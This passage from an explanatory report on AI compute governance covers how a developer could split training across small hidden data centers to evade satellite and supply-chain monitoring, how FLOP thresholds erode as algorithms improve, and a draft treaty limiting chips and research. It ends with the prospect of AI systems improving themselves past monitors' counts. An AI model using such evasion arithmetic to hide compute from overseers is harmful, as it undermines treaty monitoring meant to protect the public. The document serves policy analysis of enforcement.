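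The discoveries would probably not be independent. If all the sites used the same disguise and it worked, monitors might miss every site. In the extreme case, where the disguise works at every site or at none, the chance of discovery stays at 10 percent however many sites there are. But one discovery could expose the rest, since the sites would need to exchange data and might share suppliers, staff or a front company.

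Making the sites even smaller helps the developer only if each becomes much harder to find. With 200 sites of 1 megawatt and a 1 percent chance of discovering each, the chance of discovering at least one is 87 percent, almost the same as before. But the chance of discovering each site may fall further than this example assumes, since a 1-megawatt data center can do without the cooling towers that reveal larger sites.

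Better algorithms also reduce the number of sites a run needs. At g = 3, a run that takes 20 sites today would take seven next year and three the year after. If each site still had a 10 percent chance of discovery, the overall chance would fall from 88 percent to 52 percent and then to 27 percent. A developer who could wait would gain more from two years of progress than from dividing the run today.

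Splitting a training run among small data centers does not hide the purchase of chips. Twenty small centers need at least as many chips as one large one, so a monitor who kept good records would find just as many missing.

### Limits that fall over time

A limit stated in FLOP restricts less and less as algorithms improve. At g = 3, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP three years from now could produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. To keep forbidding the same capability, governments would have to divide the limit by g every year.

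Each cut to the limit would bring in more sites, and these would be harder to find. By one estimate, 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide are above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 are above 100 kilowatts. More people and organizations could also afford to break the rule. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other forms of enforcement do. Monitoring the use of known chips becomes more expensive as the limit falls, but it still works. For similar reasons, supply chain controls also hold up better than the search for hidden sites.

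Some proposals limit both the total size of a run and how fast a group of chips can compute. Two that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would set the speed limit at 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ FLOP per second. At the H100's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, that is about 5,000 and 50,000 chips. The lower limit is already below the 10,000 chips that satellites can find with some reliability. The higher one would fall below that level in about a year and a half if governments cut it to a third each year.

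The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with much lower thresholds. It would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also forbid anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. The United States and China would lead the treaty, and its members could change the thresholds later.

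Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows how much computing it would take to train a dangerous model, and they think setting it too high would be far worse than setting it too low. Even so, some existing models exceed it only slightly. They estimate that DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴.

The 16-chip limit fits the other two thresholds fairly well. Using 8-bit numbers at 40 percent utilization, 16 H100s would take two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so a small unmonitored cluster could hardly complete a forbidden run today. The same chips could reach 10²² FLOP in nine days.

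The fit would not last if algorithms kept improving. At g = 3, a run of 10²² FLOP would match today's run of 10²⁴ after 4.2 years. An unmonitored cluster could then do in nine days what the treaty now forbids altogether. At g = 16, it could do so after 20 months. To prevent this at g = 3, governments would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to a single H100 after two and a half. At g = 16, they would have to lower it to a single H100 after one year.

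Scher and colleagues write that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, that it is unclear whether anyone could monitor them, and that doing so would be morally undesirable anyway. Satellites already can't find clusters of 16 chips, since even the smallest data center that Koopmanschap and Barten considered holds 100. To find such clusters, the treaty would depend on supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, intelligence and inspections.

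### Limiting the research itself

The draft treaty would therefore also restrict research that makes general AI systems more capable. It would forbid some research because that work threatens the monitoring. Scher's later paper gives methods for decentralized training as an example. Approved medium-sized runs could use only methods from a permitted list. Developers could keep working on specialized systems such as self-driving cars.

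Scher and colleagues say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they defend it here as the only way to stop better algorithms from undoing the limits on chips. Under their treaty, countries would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, and governments would gain powers they could abuse. They acknowledge that no government is ready to sign it. Deciding which research to forbid would be hard too, because a better way to train a medical model might also improve a general one.

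Limits on research could greatly slow the shrinkage if they worked. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at the leading laboratories have grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and that each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. At that growth rate, all past research equals only about 1.2 years of work at today's level. If a ban cut effort to 10 percent of that level, the high end of Scher's guess, researchers would need about 12 years to double the total and thereby halve the computing that a given capability requires.

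This calculation is rough, and it assumes that progress follows effort smoothly. A small group could still make one large discovery. Scher and colleagues also worry that approaches to AI other than today's deep learning might need far less computing from the start. Limits on chips would do little to stop those approaches.

Limits on training could slow research. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if the most important gains appear only in large runs, a shortage of computing would make them harder to discover as well as to use. A treaty that capped runs at 10²⁴ FLOP might then lower g without banning any research. But even a modest run under that cap is far larger than the experiments behind half of the innovations in Barnett's study.

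AI systems that do research could instead raise g. Tadepalli examines whether they could improve themselves faster and faster with no additional chips or people. This happens in 49 percent of his simulations, though he warns that the figure is not a probability. The largest source of uncertainty is how fast efficiency improves. If it did happen, a secret project with a fixed number of chips could keep gaining capability without buying anything that a monitor could count. The worked times above would then be too long, because they assume a constant g.
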